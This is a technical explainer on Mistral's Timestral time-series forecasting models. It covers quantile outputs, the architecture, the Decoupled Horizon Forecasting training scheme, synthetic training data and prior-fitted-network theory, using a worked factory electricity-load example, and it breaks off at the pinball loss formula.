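# Mistral Timestral: four forecasting models that run without a GPU

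## What Timestral is and what a probabilistic forecast contains

Timestral is a family of four neural networks for forecasting time series, meaning quantities measured repeatedly over time, such as a shop's daily sales, the temperature of a pump or the electricity a building draws. The French company Mistral, better known for its language models, released it on 15 October 2026. Given a series of past measurements, each network returns a range of likely values for each time step that follows. The user doesn't need to train the network, which can run on an ordinary server processor.

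Mistral announced the models in *Introducing Timestral* (2026) and published the details later the same month in a technical report, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, 2026). The four models differ in their number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training and that stay fixed afterwards. The report lists 5.2, 27.8, 122.6 and 209.3 million parameters, and the models are named Timestral-5M, 28M, 123M and 209M after the rounded counts. At four bytes per parameter, the smallest model takes up 21 megabytes and the largest 837. Anyone can download the parameters, also called weights, under a modified MIT licence from Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. The code that runs them is on GitHub. All four have the same architecture and training recipe, so choosing among them mostly means trading accuracy against computing time.

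### A day of electricity load

In this invented example, a factory's meter records the average electrical load, in kilowatts, every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. At midnight, the site manager gives the model the 2,048 most recent readings, which cover 21 days and 8 hours, and asks for a forecast of the coming day's 96 readings. Petralia and colleagues use the same input and forecast lengths as a representative workload when they time the models.

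The 2,048 past readings are the context, and the 96 steps to forecast are the horizon. Three weeks of context contain 21 full daily cycles and three of each weekday, so the model can pick up both the daily and the weekly patterns of the factory. A public holiday that fell two months ago is outside the context.

The factory's load is one variate, a single quantity followed through time. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a rival family of models, defines a time series as a collection of related variates on a shared time axis. The factory's series is univariate if it contains only the load. If the manager adds a second meter or the outdoor temperature, the series becomes multivariate, and some variates may serve only to help forecast the others.

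A forecast is zero-shot when the model has not been trained or tuned on the series being forecast or on the dataset it belongs to. Timestral forecasts the factory's load zero-shot. Its parameters don't change, and its only information about this site is the 2,048 numbers. It may still have been trained on electricity loads from other datasets.

### What comes back for one time step

For each step of the horizon Timestral returns 21 numbers, which are quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The probabilities, or levels, are 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.99. If y₁ to y₂₀₄₈ are the past readings, then for each step *h* from 1 to 96 and each level τ the model computes a number *q* that should satisfy

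P(y₂₀₄₈₊ₕ ≤ *q* | y₁, …, y₂₀₄₈) = τ.

The whole answer for the factory is 96 × 21 = 2,016 numbers, nearly as many as went in. Here are 8 of the 21 for the quarter-hour that starts at 18:00, the 73rd step, again with invented values:

| Level | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (kW) | 338 | 368 | 396 | 412 | 433 | 439 | 471 | 506 |

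The value at level 0.50 is the median, here 412 kW. The load should be as likely to end up above it as below it, so it is the number to use when a plan needs a single value and errors in either direction are equally harmful. The 90% interval runs from the value at 0.05 to the value at 0.95, here from 368 to 471 kW. It extends 59 kW above the median but only 44 kW below, so in this example the load is likely to deviate further from the median on the high side than on the low side. A single value with a symmetric margin of error would not show this difference.

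Errors often cost more in one direction than in the other, which makes the median the wrong number to plan with. Suppose the factory buys its electricity a day ahead, and each kilowatt it is short costs four times as much as each kilowatt it buys but doesn't use. Buying one more kilowatt saves 4 units if the load turns out higher than the amount bought, and wastes 1 unit if it doesn't. The extra kilowatt is worth buying as long as 4 × P(load above the amount) is larger than P(load below it). The two are equal when the probability of the load falling below the amount is 4/5, so the factory should buy the 0.80 quantile, 439 kW, which is 27 kW more than the median. In general, the right quantile level is the cost of a shortfall divided by the sum of the two costs. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about staffing and energy trading, where the cost of the worst plausible outcomes affects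 the decision more than the expected outcome does.

The interval can also serve as a threshold for alerts, a use Mistral suggests. Even when nothing is wrong, about one reading in ten should fall outside a 90% interval, which comes to nine or ten false alarms a day for one meter. With the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as limits, the number drops to about two. The outer quantiles also help estimate the risk of exceeding a hard limit. If the factory's grid connection is rated at 500 kW, the forecast chance of exceeding it at 18:00 is between 1% and 5%, since 500 lies between the table's values at 0.95 and 0.99. That may be reason enough to postpone charging the forklifts. The 21 quantile levels give no direct estimate for an event that should happen once in a thousand quarter-hours.

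All of these readings assume that the forecast's probabilities are accurate for the factory's own data. The manager can check this by counting how often past outcomes fell below each predicted quantile.

Each quantile describes one quarter-hour on its own, so a line through the 96 values at level 0.95 is not a limit that the load has a 95% chance of staying below until midnight. If the 96 outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one reading above the line would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or more than 99%. The true figure is lower, because a hot afternoon or a late shift raises many neighbouring readings together, but it is normally well above 5%. For the same reason, the manager cannot add up the 96 upper quantiles to get an upper quantile for the day's total consumption. The sum is usually too high, because it assumes high consumption in every quarter-hour. The output also does not include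 the distribution of the day's peak, on which many electricity tariffs depend.

Meyer and colleagues describe the alternative, in which the model draws complete sample paths. Each path is a possible course of the whole day, so totals and peaks can be calculated directly from the paths. Sampling takes more computing, and most recent models, including Timestral, return quantiles instead.

### Fitting one series, one dataset, or none

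Forecasters have long had methods for the factory's problem. The classical one is ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. It starts by replacing the readings with the differences between consecutive ones, Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁, which removes a steady trend (the "integrated" part). It then predicts the next difference from recent differences (autoregressive) and from its own recent errors (moving average). With one term of each kind the model is

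Δyₜ = c + φ Δyₜ₋₁ + θ εₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is the part of step *t* that the model fails to predict. Fitting it means finding the values of c, φ and θ that best suit this one meter's history. A seasonal variant adds terms that look back a whole cycle, here 96 steps. With an assumption about how the errors are distributed, ARIMA also gives a range and not just a single value.

Such a model has few parameters, runs on any computer, and lets an analyst inspect every term. But fitting is laborious, because a company with 3,000 meters needs 3,000 fits and must refit the model for a site that changes its shifts or installs new machinery. A meter that went live two days ago has almost no data to fit.

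Neural networks can be fitted to a whole dataset instead of to each series separately. PatchTST, from 2023, cuts the window of past readings into short runs of consecutive steps and passes them through a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. One PatchTST network can learn from all 3,000 meters at once and capture nonlinear patterns that ARIMA cannot. But as Meyer and colleagues note, it gives one value per step without indicating uncertainty, takes one variate at a time, and generalises poorly beyond the dataset it was trained on. A company that also wants to forecast water consumption has to train again.

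A time series foundation model removes that step too. Its developers train it once on a large and varied collection of series, and its users only run it. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ability to forecast new series without further training to temporal patterns that many kinds of series share. A daily cycle with a dip at the weekend looks much the same in electricity, web traffic and road traffic, and a model trained on thousands of such cycles may recognise one from three weeks of data. PatchTST itself now has a pretrained descendant, which IBM published in September 2026 (IBM Research, *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license*, 2026).

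How much a user gains from this is disputed. In the March 2026 essay *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, the blogger shako, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, wrote that these models were still in a "knife fight" with statistical methods half a century old. He expects them to find limited uses, and expects forecasting to shift to general AI agents that study one problem at a time and fit a tailored statistical model to it. TimesFM-3, t0 and Timestral have all come out since his essay, and Meyer and colleagues report that the best pretrained models now beat tuned, task-specific ones on public benchmarks.

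That answers part of the objection. A benchmark score is an average over many datasets, and a model with the best average can still forecast the factory's meter less accurately than a good analyst who knows about the new furnace and the August shutdown. The part about agents is harder to dismiss. A pretrained model mainly saves the work of fitting and refitting, and if an agent can do that work cheaply, the saving shrinks. For 3,000 meters and a new forecast every 15 minutes, though, a model that needs no fitting is still simpler to run, and it makes a sensible first baseline for whatever the agent builds.

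### The other pretrained models

Timestral entered a crowded field. Five other models or families come up most often in comparisons with it:

- Chronos-2, from Amazon, has 120 million parameters according to timecopilot's *v0.0.21*, the release notes of a forecasting library that includes it.
- Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the largest about twelve times the size of Timestral-209M.
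- TimesFM-3, from Google, has 331 million parameters and returns nine quantiles per step, from 0.1 to 0.9, as Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, explain, so the widest interval it gives directly is 80%.
- TiRex-2, from NXAI, is the smallest of the single models at 82.5 million parameters, a figure from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), and it uses a recurrent network along the time axis where most of the others use a Transformer.
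- t0-gamma, with 256 million parameters, is a later member of the family that Meyer and colleagues describe, and its maker is The Forecasting Company.

These models are all small compared with language models, so they can run without a graphics processor (GPU). Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of parameters by the numbers that represent the input. The multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU, which has thousands of simple arithmetic units, can do many of them at once. A server's central processor (CPU) has perhaps a few dozen cores. That is too few to make a model with hundreds of billions of parameters usable, but a CPU can run a model with 5 or 200 million in a fraction of a second.

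A GPU would still be faster, but a forecasting service may not need the speed. Petralia and colleagues calculate that forecasting 100,000 series every 15 minutes keeps between 2 and 32 CPU cores busy, depending on the model. One NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, finishes the same batch in 5 to 27 seconds and would be idle for at least 97% of every 15-minute interval unless its owner had other work for it. The factory has only a few meters, so it needs far less computing power. It can run the forecast on the server that already collects the readings, without renting a GPU or sending its data to someone who has one.

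Other forecasting models can also run without a GPU. The package page for The Forecasting Company's *tfc-t0* offers a compressed version of t0-alpha, an older model with 102 million parameters, that runs on CPUs and in a web browser. The smaller Toto models could in principle run on a CPU too. The case for Timestral therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are for the processor time they take.

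## How a single pass through the network produces a forecast

Timestral computes all 96 quarter-hours of the factory's forecast in one forward pass, a single run of numbers through the network from input to output. Some earlier models need a separate pass for every 32 or 64 steps of the horizon, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes. A single pass takes less processor time, but the network has to forecast the evening without a finished forecast of the morning to build on. It can do this well only if it has been trained to make such forecasts, and Timestral's main technical novelty is how it does that training.

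### From kilowatts to tokens

Timestral cuts the 2,048 readings into 64 patches of 32 consecutive readings each. At one reading every 15 minutes, a patch covers eight hours, so each of the factory's days divides into three patches, starting at midnight, 08:00 and 16:00. Patches reduce the computation because the network's central operation compares its inputs in pairs. The 64 patches form 4,096 pairs, whereas 2,048 single readings would form about 4.2 million.

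Shorter patches give the network a more detailed view of the data but more units to compare. In *Toto 2.0* (2026), Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues halved the patches of Datadog's model from 64 steps to 32, which doubled the number of units. A fixed grid of patches can also fit a series badly. With hourly readings, a 32-step patch covers 32 hours, so 08:00 falls at different positions in successive patches, and the network has to learn that these are the same time of day. Meyer and colleagues mention two models, TS-ICL and Falcon-X, that avoid such artificial cuts by not using a grid.

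The values also need rescaling, because one set of parameters has to serve a factory that draws hundreds of kilowatts and a shop that sells three umbrellas a day. Timestral subtracts a mean μ from each reading *y*, divides by a standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the readings spread around the mean), and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

x = asinh((y − μ) / σ), where asinh(z) = ln(z + √(z² + 1)).

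For small *z* the function is almost equal to *z*, and for large *z* it grows only as fast as a logarithm. If the factory's mean is 310 kW and its standard deviation is 85 kW, a reading of 412 kW is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and becomes 1.02. A faulty reading of 2,010 kW is 20 standard deviations above the mean and becomes 3.69, which still stands out but is much closer to the other values.

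Timestral computes μ and σ causally, using only the readings up to the end of each patch. This matters in training, where the network forecasts from many points within one series and the readings after each point are the answers. If a factory doubled its load in the third week, a mean taken over the whole series would already be too high in the first week. The network could learn to use that hint, which it won't have when the manager asks for a forecast, because all 2,048 readings will then lie in the past. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) uses a single mean and standard deviation for the whole history. That is safe because each of its training examples has only one point at which the past ends and the forecast begins.

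A small two-layer network then turns each patch into a token, a vector of 192 numbers in Timestral-5M and 768 in Timestral-209M. Its input is the 32 rescaled values and 32 flags that mark missing readings. The input doesn't include dates, clock times or the 15-minute interval between readings, so the model can detect the factory's daily cycle only from repetition in the load every three patches, and the weekly cycle only from repetition every 21.

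The 96 future steps need three more tokens, which have no readings to embed. These prediction tokens start as copies of one vector that the network learned in training, and they differ only in their positions. If the horizon isn't a multiple of 32, the model rounds it up. For 100 steps, it uses four prediction tokens, which cover 128 steps, and discards the last 28. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same rule for a related type of network, which also cuts off the end of its last patch.

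### How the tokens exchange information

At this point the prediction tokens contain nothing about the factory. Attention, the operation at the core of a Transformer, brings the information to them. The network multiplies every token by three learned tables of numbers, which gives each token three new vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of each token *j* that *i* is allowed to draw on, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the standard form of attention, with vectors of length *d*, the weights are

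wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

and token *i* receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ. Take the prediction token for 16:00 to midnight, and suppose that only three past patches matter: yesterday evening, the same evening last week, and last night's small hours. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of what the token receives comes from yesterday evening. The learned tables are the same for every series, but the weights depend on the data. This is how a network with fixed parameters can adapt to a factory it has never been trained on.

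Timestral runs several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers. The smallest model has three heads per layer and the largest has twelve, so one head could track the daily cycle while another tracks the weekend. The network also uses rotary position embedding, which rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so the scores reflect how many patches lie between two tokens.

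Timestral's 64 context tokens use causal attention, so each can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, whereas bidirectional attention would let every token draw on every other. The token for patch 10, for example, combines information only from patches 0 to 10. Each of the three prediction tokens draws on all 64 context tokens, itself and any earlier prediction tokens. Context tokens never draw on prediction tokens.

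For a single series without extra inputs, the forecast for the first eight hours is the same whether the manager asks for one day or ten, because it doesn't depend on the later prediction tokens. In a bidirectional model, that forecast could change with the length of the horizon, since the tokens for the first morning can also draw on those for the tenth day.

After attention, a small network called a feed-forward layer transforms the information in each token separately. Each block has one attention layer along the time axis and one feed-forward layer. Timestral-5M has 8 blocks and Timestral-209M has 24. Every fourth block also has attention between series, which has no other series to draw on when the manager supplies only one.

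### From three tokens to 2,016 numbers

The forecast comes only from the three prediction tokens. A small final network, the quantile head, turns each token into 21 quantiles for each of its 32 steps. This gives 672 numbers per token and 2,016 for the day.

A head that computed 21 separate numbers per step could produce quantiles that contradict each other. If its 0.90 quantile were 450 kW and its 0.95 quantile were 445 kW, the load would have a 95% chance of staying below 445 kW but a 90% chance of staying below 450 kW, which is impossible. Forecasters call this quantile crossing. One remedy is to sort the numbers afterwards, as Khwaja and colleagues do in Toto 2.0. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) also sort TimesFM-3's nine quantiles in *Foundation or Formula?*, which compares that model with classical methods.

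Timestral's head produces quantiles that cannot cross. It computes the median directly, then works outwards one level at a time, adding a positive increment at each step above the median and subtracting one at each step below. The increments are positive because the head passes each raw output *u* through softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ), which is above zero for every *u*. Meyer and colleagues use the same function in t0-alpha, but start from the lowest quantile and work upwards.

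The 18:00 quarter-hour is the ninth step of the third prediction token. Its median is 412 kW, which becomes 1.016 when rescaled with the mean and standard deviation above. Adding nine increments totaling 0.379 gives the 0.95 quantile, 1.395, and adding a tenth increment of 0.177 gives the 0.99 quantile, 1.573. Timestral converts these values back to kilowatts with y = μ + σ sinh(x), which gives 471 and 506 kW. Because *y* increases with *x*, the quantiles stay in order.

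This conversion handles the forecast patches in order, because Timestral rescales each one with the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the end of the previous patch. For the evening patch, those values include the 64 steps since midnight, which haven't happened yet, so the model uses its own predicted medians instead. These make up 3% of the 2,112 values and hardly change the result. With a short history and a long horizon, medians could make up most of the values. Training uses the same substitution, so the network can learn to compensate. The conversion is simple arithmetic done after the network has finished, so it doesn't require a second pass.

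The published timings do include a second pass, because Petralia and colleagues use symmetric averaging in the *Timestral* report, in which the model also forecasts the series with all its signs reversed. Reversing the sign of the 0.05 quantile from that forecast gives another estimate of the original series' 0.95 quantile, and the procedure averages the two. This cancels any tendency of the network to treat rises and falls differently. The two passes are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel.

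### Four ways to forecast several patches ahead

Developers use several methods to extend a forecast from one patch to many, and these differ mostly in how they train the model. Petralia and colleagues compare them on a training series of seven patches, numbered 0 to 6. If the series is the factory's load from the start of a Monday, patch 2 covers Monday evening, patch 5 covers Tuesday evening and patch 6 covers the early hours of Wednesday.

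**Patch-by-patch autoregression.** The original TimesFM and Toto 1.0 use causal attention and forecast only the next patch. This makes training efficient because the output at each patch is a forecast of the following one, so one pass over the seven patches yields six forecasts to learn from. To forecast beyond the next patch, the model has to append its own forecast to the history as if it were data and run again. A horizon of 1,024 steps takes Toto 1.0 up to 16 runs in sequence, and an error in the first carries over into all the others. Khwaja and colleagues found every size of Toto 2.0, which needs one run, faster than Toto 1.0 at that horizon, even though the largest has about 16 times as many parameters.

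Autoregression also distorts the uncertainty if the model appends a single value per step, because the next run uses that value as if it were certain. Drawing sample paths avoids this problem but is slow. When Meyer and colleagues compared Toto with other models on 12 benchmark tasks, its sampling took roughly two hours.

**Bidirectional encoding.** Chronos-2 and Falcon-2.0 place empty tokens for the whole horizon after the context and let all tokens draw on one another. One pass produces the entire horizon, and each context token can use everything the manager has supplied, including the patches after it. In training, however, each pass covers only one starting point. If patch 4 is a forecast target, no context token may contain information about it, but with bidirectional attention patch 4 would influence the tokens of patches 0 to 3 as soon as it entered the network. A forecast from a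 different starting point therefore needs a new pass over the history. For a series of 256 patches with a forecast starting every four patches, these passes process more than 8,000 tokens in total.

*TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) introduced **Contiguous Patch Masking (CPM)**, which keeps processing causal and still lets the network forecast several patches ahead. During training, it replaces runs of consecutive patches with empty tokens. In the seven-patch example, it hides patches 2, 4 and 5. The network then has to forecast patch 3 from patches 0 and 1, two patches ahead. Patch 3 is the last visible patch before the second gap, so the network forecasts patch 4 one patch ahead, patch 5 two ahead and patch 6 three ahead. To make a real forecast, the model appends empty tokens for the horizon and fills them all in one pass. Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and the t0 models have adopted the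 method.

The weakness of masking is that later forecasts can't use the masked patch either. Masking patch 2 makes the network forecast patch 3 from two patches ahead, but it also hides patch 2 when the network forecasts patches 4 to 6. In the factory's case, the network has to forecast Tuesday evening without having seen Monday evening, the only earlier evening in the series.

The loss grows with the horizon, because a forecast *d* patches ahead requires hiding the *d* − 1 patches before it. Training Toto 2.0 to forecast 32 patches ahead would require hiding 31 of the 128 patches in its training window. Khwaja and colleagues chose to hide at most 16 patches in a row, which allows training on forecasts up to 17 patches, or 544 steps, ahead. On synthetic signals, they found that single-pass forecasts were generally stable up to about 768 steps. Meyer and colleagues also hide up to 16 patches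 in a row during training, and acknowledge that t0-alpha extrapolates when it forecasts 1,024 steps in one pass.

Timestral's method, Decoupled Horizon Forecasting (DHF), gives each patch two tokens at the same position in training. The context token holds the patch's observed values, and the prediction token forecasts them. Training divides the series into forecast blocks of random length, which in the example are patch 1, patches 2 and 3, and patches 4 to 6. Each prediction token draws on the context tokens from before its block and on the block's prediction tokens up to its own position, so it can't use the observed values of the patch it forecasts.

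Both methods practise the same distances in this example, but from different histories:

| Patch to forecast | Patches ahead | Observed patches under CPM | Observed patches under DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

With DHF, Mistral could choose how often the network trained on each forecast distance without removing any history, and it used blocks of up to 32 patches. DHF also distinguishes patches that are missing because the meter failed from those that are missing because they lie in the future, which look identical under CPM. Timestral represents a patch lost to a failed meter as a context token with its missing-value flags set, and uses prediction tokens for the future. Mistral can still hide some readings in training to prepare the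 network for faulty data, but these gaps can start and end at any step and are unrelated to the forecast distances.

Training uses roughly twice as many tokens, because every patch except the first also needs a prediction token. The seven patches become 13 tokens, and a training series of 8,192 steps has 511 tokens instead of 256. In ordinary attention, twice the tokens would mean four times the comparisons, but the restrictions in DHF keep the increase to a factor of two. A prediction token for patch *j* whose block begins at patch *b* draws on *b* context tokens and *j* − *b* + 1 prediction tokens. The total is *j* + 1, the same as for the context token for patch *j*. The restrictions save computation only if the software skips the forbidden pairs instead of computing and then discarding them.

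The extra tokens are needed only in training, where they forecast patches of the past whose outcomes the network can learn from. When the factory's manager uses the model, it needs prediction tokens only for the horizon. A forecast of the coming day therefore takes 64 context tokens and 3 prediction tokens, about the same total as a CPM model would process.

It is unclear how much DHF contributes to Timestral's accuracy, because the *Timestral* report contains no experiment that trains the same network on the same data with each method. Models trained with CPM score lower on the benchmarks, but they also differ from Timestral in training data and size. The argument for DHF is sound, since training with complete histories is closer to the conditions in which the network will be used. However, DHF prevents context tokens from using later patches of the history, which Chronos-2's context tokens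 can use. Timestral's prediction tokens use the whole history, which may make up for most of this limitation.

### Horizons longer than 1,024 steps

The longest block in training had 32 patches, so one pass can forecast up to 1,024 steps. That is 10 days and 16 hours for the factory, almost 43 days for hourly data, and 17 minutes for a sensor that reports every second.

For longer horizons, Timestral can forecast in blocks of 1,024 steps. After each block, it appends the medians to the history as if they were readings, then forecasts the next block. This is also autoregression, and it has the same effect on the uncertainty as in a patch-by-patch model, but it takes far fewer runs. The quantiles in the second block are calculated as if the load had followed the median exactly for the first ten days, so they leave out the chance that it didn't.

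A random walk shows how large the effect can get. Suppose a quantity changes at each step by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 kW. After 1,025 steps, the true standard deviation of the outcome is √1,025, or about 32 kW. An otherwise perfect forecaster that took the first 1,024 medians for real readings would treat the level at step 1,024 as known and put the standard deviation at step 1,025 at 1 kW. Its 90% interval for step 1,025 would contain the outcome only about 4% of the time. By step 2,048 the interval would have widened again, but would still contain the outcome only about three quarters of the time.

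The factory's load is a milder case because it keeps returning to its daily pattern, so a surprise at noon on Tuesday has little effect on the following week. The intervals would be too narrow for some hours after the second block starts and then recover most of their width. A second effect may last longer. Medians form a smooth curve without the random variation of real readings, and after the first block they make up 1,024 of the 3,072 values in the history. A network that estimates the noise in a series from its history is therefore likely to underestimate it.

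Meyer and colleagues avoid part of this problem in t0-alpha. They make one copy of the history for each of the model's five quantile levels, extend each copy with the forecasts for its own level, and pool the results. They tested this by forecasting 3,072 steps for up to 32 series from each of seven datasets, with readings every 5 to 15 minutes. They scored the forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution. Beyond the first 1,024 steps, the five-copy method had on average 4.8% less error than the median method. A single pass stretched to the full 3,072 steps was almost as accurate as the five-copy method, which took 14 times as long. The median method was slower and less accurate than the stretched pass.

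That evidence is from t0-alpha, and Timestral may behave differently. In a pass of more than 32 patches, Timestral would forecast further ahead than it ever did in training, and Petralia and colleagues report no test of either method. The experiment's most useful result probably applies to Timestral too, because it concerns the data more than the model. When Meyer and colleagues replaced the forecasts in the history with actual readings every 1,024 steps, the error fell by more than any choice of method could achieve. The factory's manager should therefore run a new forecast each night and not rely on the second half of a three-week one. If a decision requires a forecast six weeks ahead, the manager can use hourly averages to fit it into a single pass, but the forecast will not show the short peaks within each hour.

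Even within one pass, the intervals may not widen correctly as the horizon grows. Khwaja and colleagues list correct widening among the properties that pretrained models still lack and classical methods have, at least when the classical model suits the series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adler and colleagues, which tested five pretrained models on six public datasets and found that the gap between stated and actual probabilities grew with the length of the forecast. A check of Timestral's intervals should therefore look at the first and last hours of the horizon separately.

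### Why the quantiles do not add up

The sum of the 96 upper quantiles overshoots the upper quantile of the day's total by an amount that depends on how closely the quarter-hour errors move together, which Timestral's output does not include. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the 0.95 quantile lies 59 kW above the median in every quarter-hour. The sum of the upper quantiles is then 1,416 kWh above the sum of the medians. That would be the correct margin for the day's 0.95 quantile only if all 96 errors always rose and fell together. If the errors were independent, highs and lows would largely cancel out, and the correct margin would be 145 kWh. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.9 that faded steadily with distance, it would be about 600 kWh.

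The medians don't add up exactly either. At 18:00 the distribution extends further up than down, so the average outcome is probably above the median. Over 96 such steps these differences accumulate, and the sum of the medians underestimates the day's consumption.

A manager who needs the daily total can add up the past readings for each day and have the model forecast the totals, so that its quantiles apply to the total directly. The same method works for daily peaks. Both need a longer record, because the 2,048 readings that fill 64 patches at 15-minute intervals cover only 21 complete days, and 21 daily values are too few to fill one patch.

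## How the models were trained to forecast series they have not seen

Timestral forecasts from the factory's 2,048 readings using what it learned earlier from other series. Mistral generated most of those series with computer programs. The longer first part of the training used only these synthetic series, and Mistral added real measurements only at the end.

### Two stages of training

Pretraining, the longer stage, uses only synthetic series, with a context of 8,192 time steps. Post-training starts from the resulting parameters and uses a mixture of real and synthetic series, with a context of 32,768 steps. It updates the parameters far fewer times, but Petralia and colleagues don't say how many updates either stage took. For comparison, Amazon also trained Chronos-2 in two stages. In an extended manuscript from October 2026, Ansari and colleagues report 2 million updates with up to 2,048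 steps of context, then 100,000 updates with up to 8,192.

The split saves computation. A series of 8,192 steps has 256 patches and one of 32,768 has 1,024, so attention has to compare about 16 times as many pairs of tokens in the longer series. The network can learn what a daily cycle or a sudden jump looks like from the shorter series, and it needs the longer ones mainly for slow patterns. With hourly data, 8,192 steps cover 341 days, just short of one annual cycle, while 32,768 cover more than three and a half years. At the factory's 15-minute interval, even the longer context covers only 341 days.

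After its own long-context stage, Chronos-2 predicted distributions with 2.6% less error on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks with many high-frequency series. But Chronos-2 had trained on real data from the start, whereas Mistral introduced real data and longer context at the same time, so any gain from Timestral's post-training could come from either.

### What the generators make

A synthetic series typically combines a trend, seasonal patterns and noise. A simple generator for something like the factory's load could be

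yₜ = ℓ + b·t + a₁·s₁(t mod 96) + a₂·s₂(t mod 672) + εₜ,

where ℓ is the starting level, b the slope of the trend, s₁ and s₂ the shapes of a daily and a weekly cycle, a₁ and a₂ their sizes, and εₜ the noise. The program draws all of these at random, including the lengths of the cycles, and writes out one series. Then it draws again. The next series might have a cycle of 24 steps, a falling trend and ten times the noise.

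Patterns in real series sometimes change, so Mistral's generators also produce series with regime changes, level shifts and brief local events. In a regime change, a series switches to a different behaviour, as when a plant goes from two shifts to three. Some of the generated series consist of counts, such as the number of umbrellas a shop sells in a day. Petralia and colleagues name these families but publish no formulas or settings for them.

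Other developers describe their generators in more detail. *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that combines 24 kinds of process and then adds the flaws of real recordings, such as values cut off at a sensor's upper limit or rounded by a meter. It can apply different flaws to the same series to train the network to ignore them.

For groups of related series, Mistral starts with independent signals and makes them depend on each other, both linearly and nonlinearly. It cites Chronos-2 as one precedent for this step. In that paper, Ansari and colleagues use four methods. Two of them link values at the same time step. A random table of weights can turn the signals into sums, such as 0.7 times one signal plus 0.2 times another, and a small neural network with random parameters can mix them nonlinearly. The other two create delays. A random linear rule lets one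 series respond to earlier values of another, as a heating load might depend on the outdoor temperature two hours earlier, and a random recurrent network does the same nonlinearly.

These signals don't represent real quantities such as temperature or load, and the relationships between them change from one example to the next, so memorising those relationships wouldn't help. The network has to learn to detect from the context whether one series helps to predict another. Often it doesn't, so Si Salem and colleagues include irrelevant inputs in their examples.

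### Why invented series can teach real forecasting

Petralia and colleagues explain the approach with prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), an idea that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let *f* stand for a process, meaning a complete recipe for producing a series, such as the equation above with all its values filled in. The generators produce some processes often and others rarely or never. These frequencies are the prior, written p(f), and they play the part of a forecaster's beliefs before seeing any data. Once the past readings are known, the ideal forecast is

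p(future | past) = ∫ p(future | past, f) · p(f | past) df.

The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts from every process that could have produced the past readings, giving more weight to the processes that fit those readings better. It accounts for both the noise within each process and the uncertainty about which process is at work.

With a rich set of generators, the integral is too complicated to calculate for each new series, so a PFN learns to approximate it. In each training example, a program draws a process, generates a series from it and hides the end, and the network predicts the hidden part. Over many examples, similar histories continue in different ways, in proportions set by the prior. Predictions that reflect those proportions have the lowest average error, so training the network brings its predictions closer to the integral without calculating it.

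As a simplified example with two processes, suppose the generators make calm and erratic series equally often. In both, the 18:00 load scatters around a known daily pattern, with a standard deviation of 20 kW in calm series and 60 kW in erratic ones. On the last three evenings, the factory's load missed the pattern by +10, −25 and +15 kW. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, these misses are 9.4 times as likely in a calm series as in an erratic one, so the weights are about 90% for calm and 10% for erratic. The 0.95 quantile for tonight is then 38 kW above the pattern. It would be 33 kW above if the series were certainly calm, and the chance that it is erratic adds the other 5 kW.

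The prior can distort this interval in either direction:

- **Too noisy.** If the generators make nine erratic series for every calm one, the same three evenings put the 0.95 quantile 76 kW above the pattern. For a factory that is in fact calm, the 90% interval contains practically every outcome, so it is too wide to be useful for alerts.
- **Too tame.** If the generators make only calm series, the 0.95 quantile stays at 33 kW whatever the history looks like. For a factory that is in fact erratic, the 90% interval contains only 42% of the outcomes.

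A longer history corrects the noisy prior. After 21 evenings with similar misses, the evidence favours the calm process by more than a million to one, so it hardly matters that the generators made erratic series more often. More history cannot correct the tame prior in this calculation, because a process that starts with zero weight stays at zero. A real network may generalise somewhat beyond its training examples, but the theory does not guarantee this. It is therefore safer for a generator to include too many kinds of behaviour than too few, although this widens the intervals for series with short histories.

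This account describes how an ideally trained network would forecast series that resemble its training data. Whether factory loads resemble the series Mistral invented is an empirical question. Post-training helps because it adds real series to the prior.

### The pinball loss

Training needs a measure of error that rewards correct quantiles, and Mistral uses the pinball loss. If *y* is the outcome, *q* the prediction for level τ, and e = y − q the miss, the loss is

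ρ(e) = max(τ·e, (τ − 1)·e).

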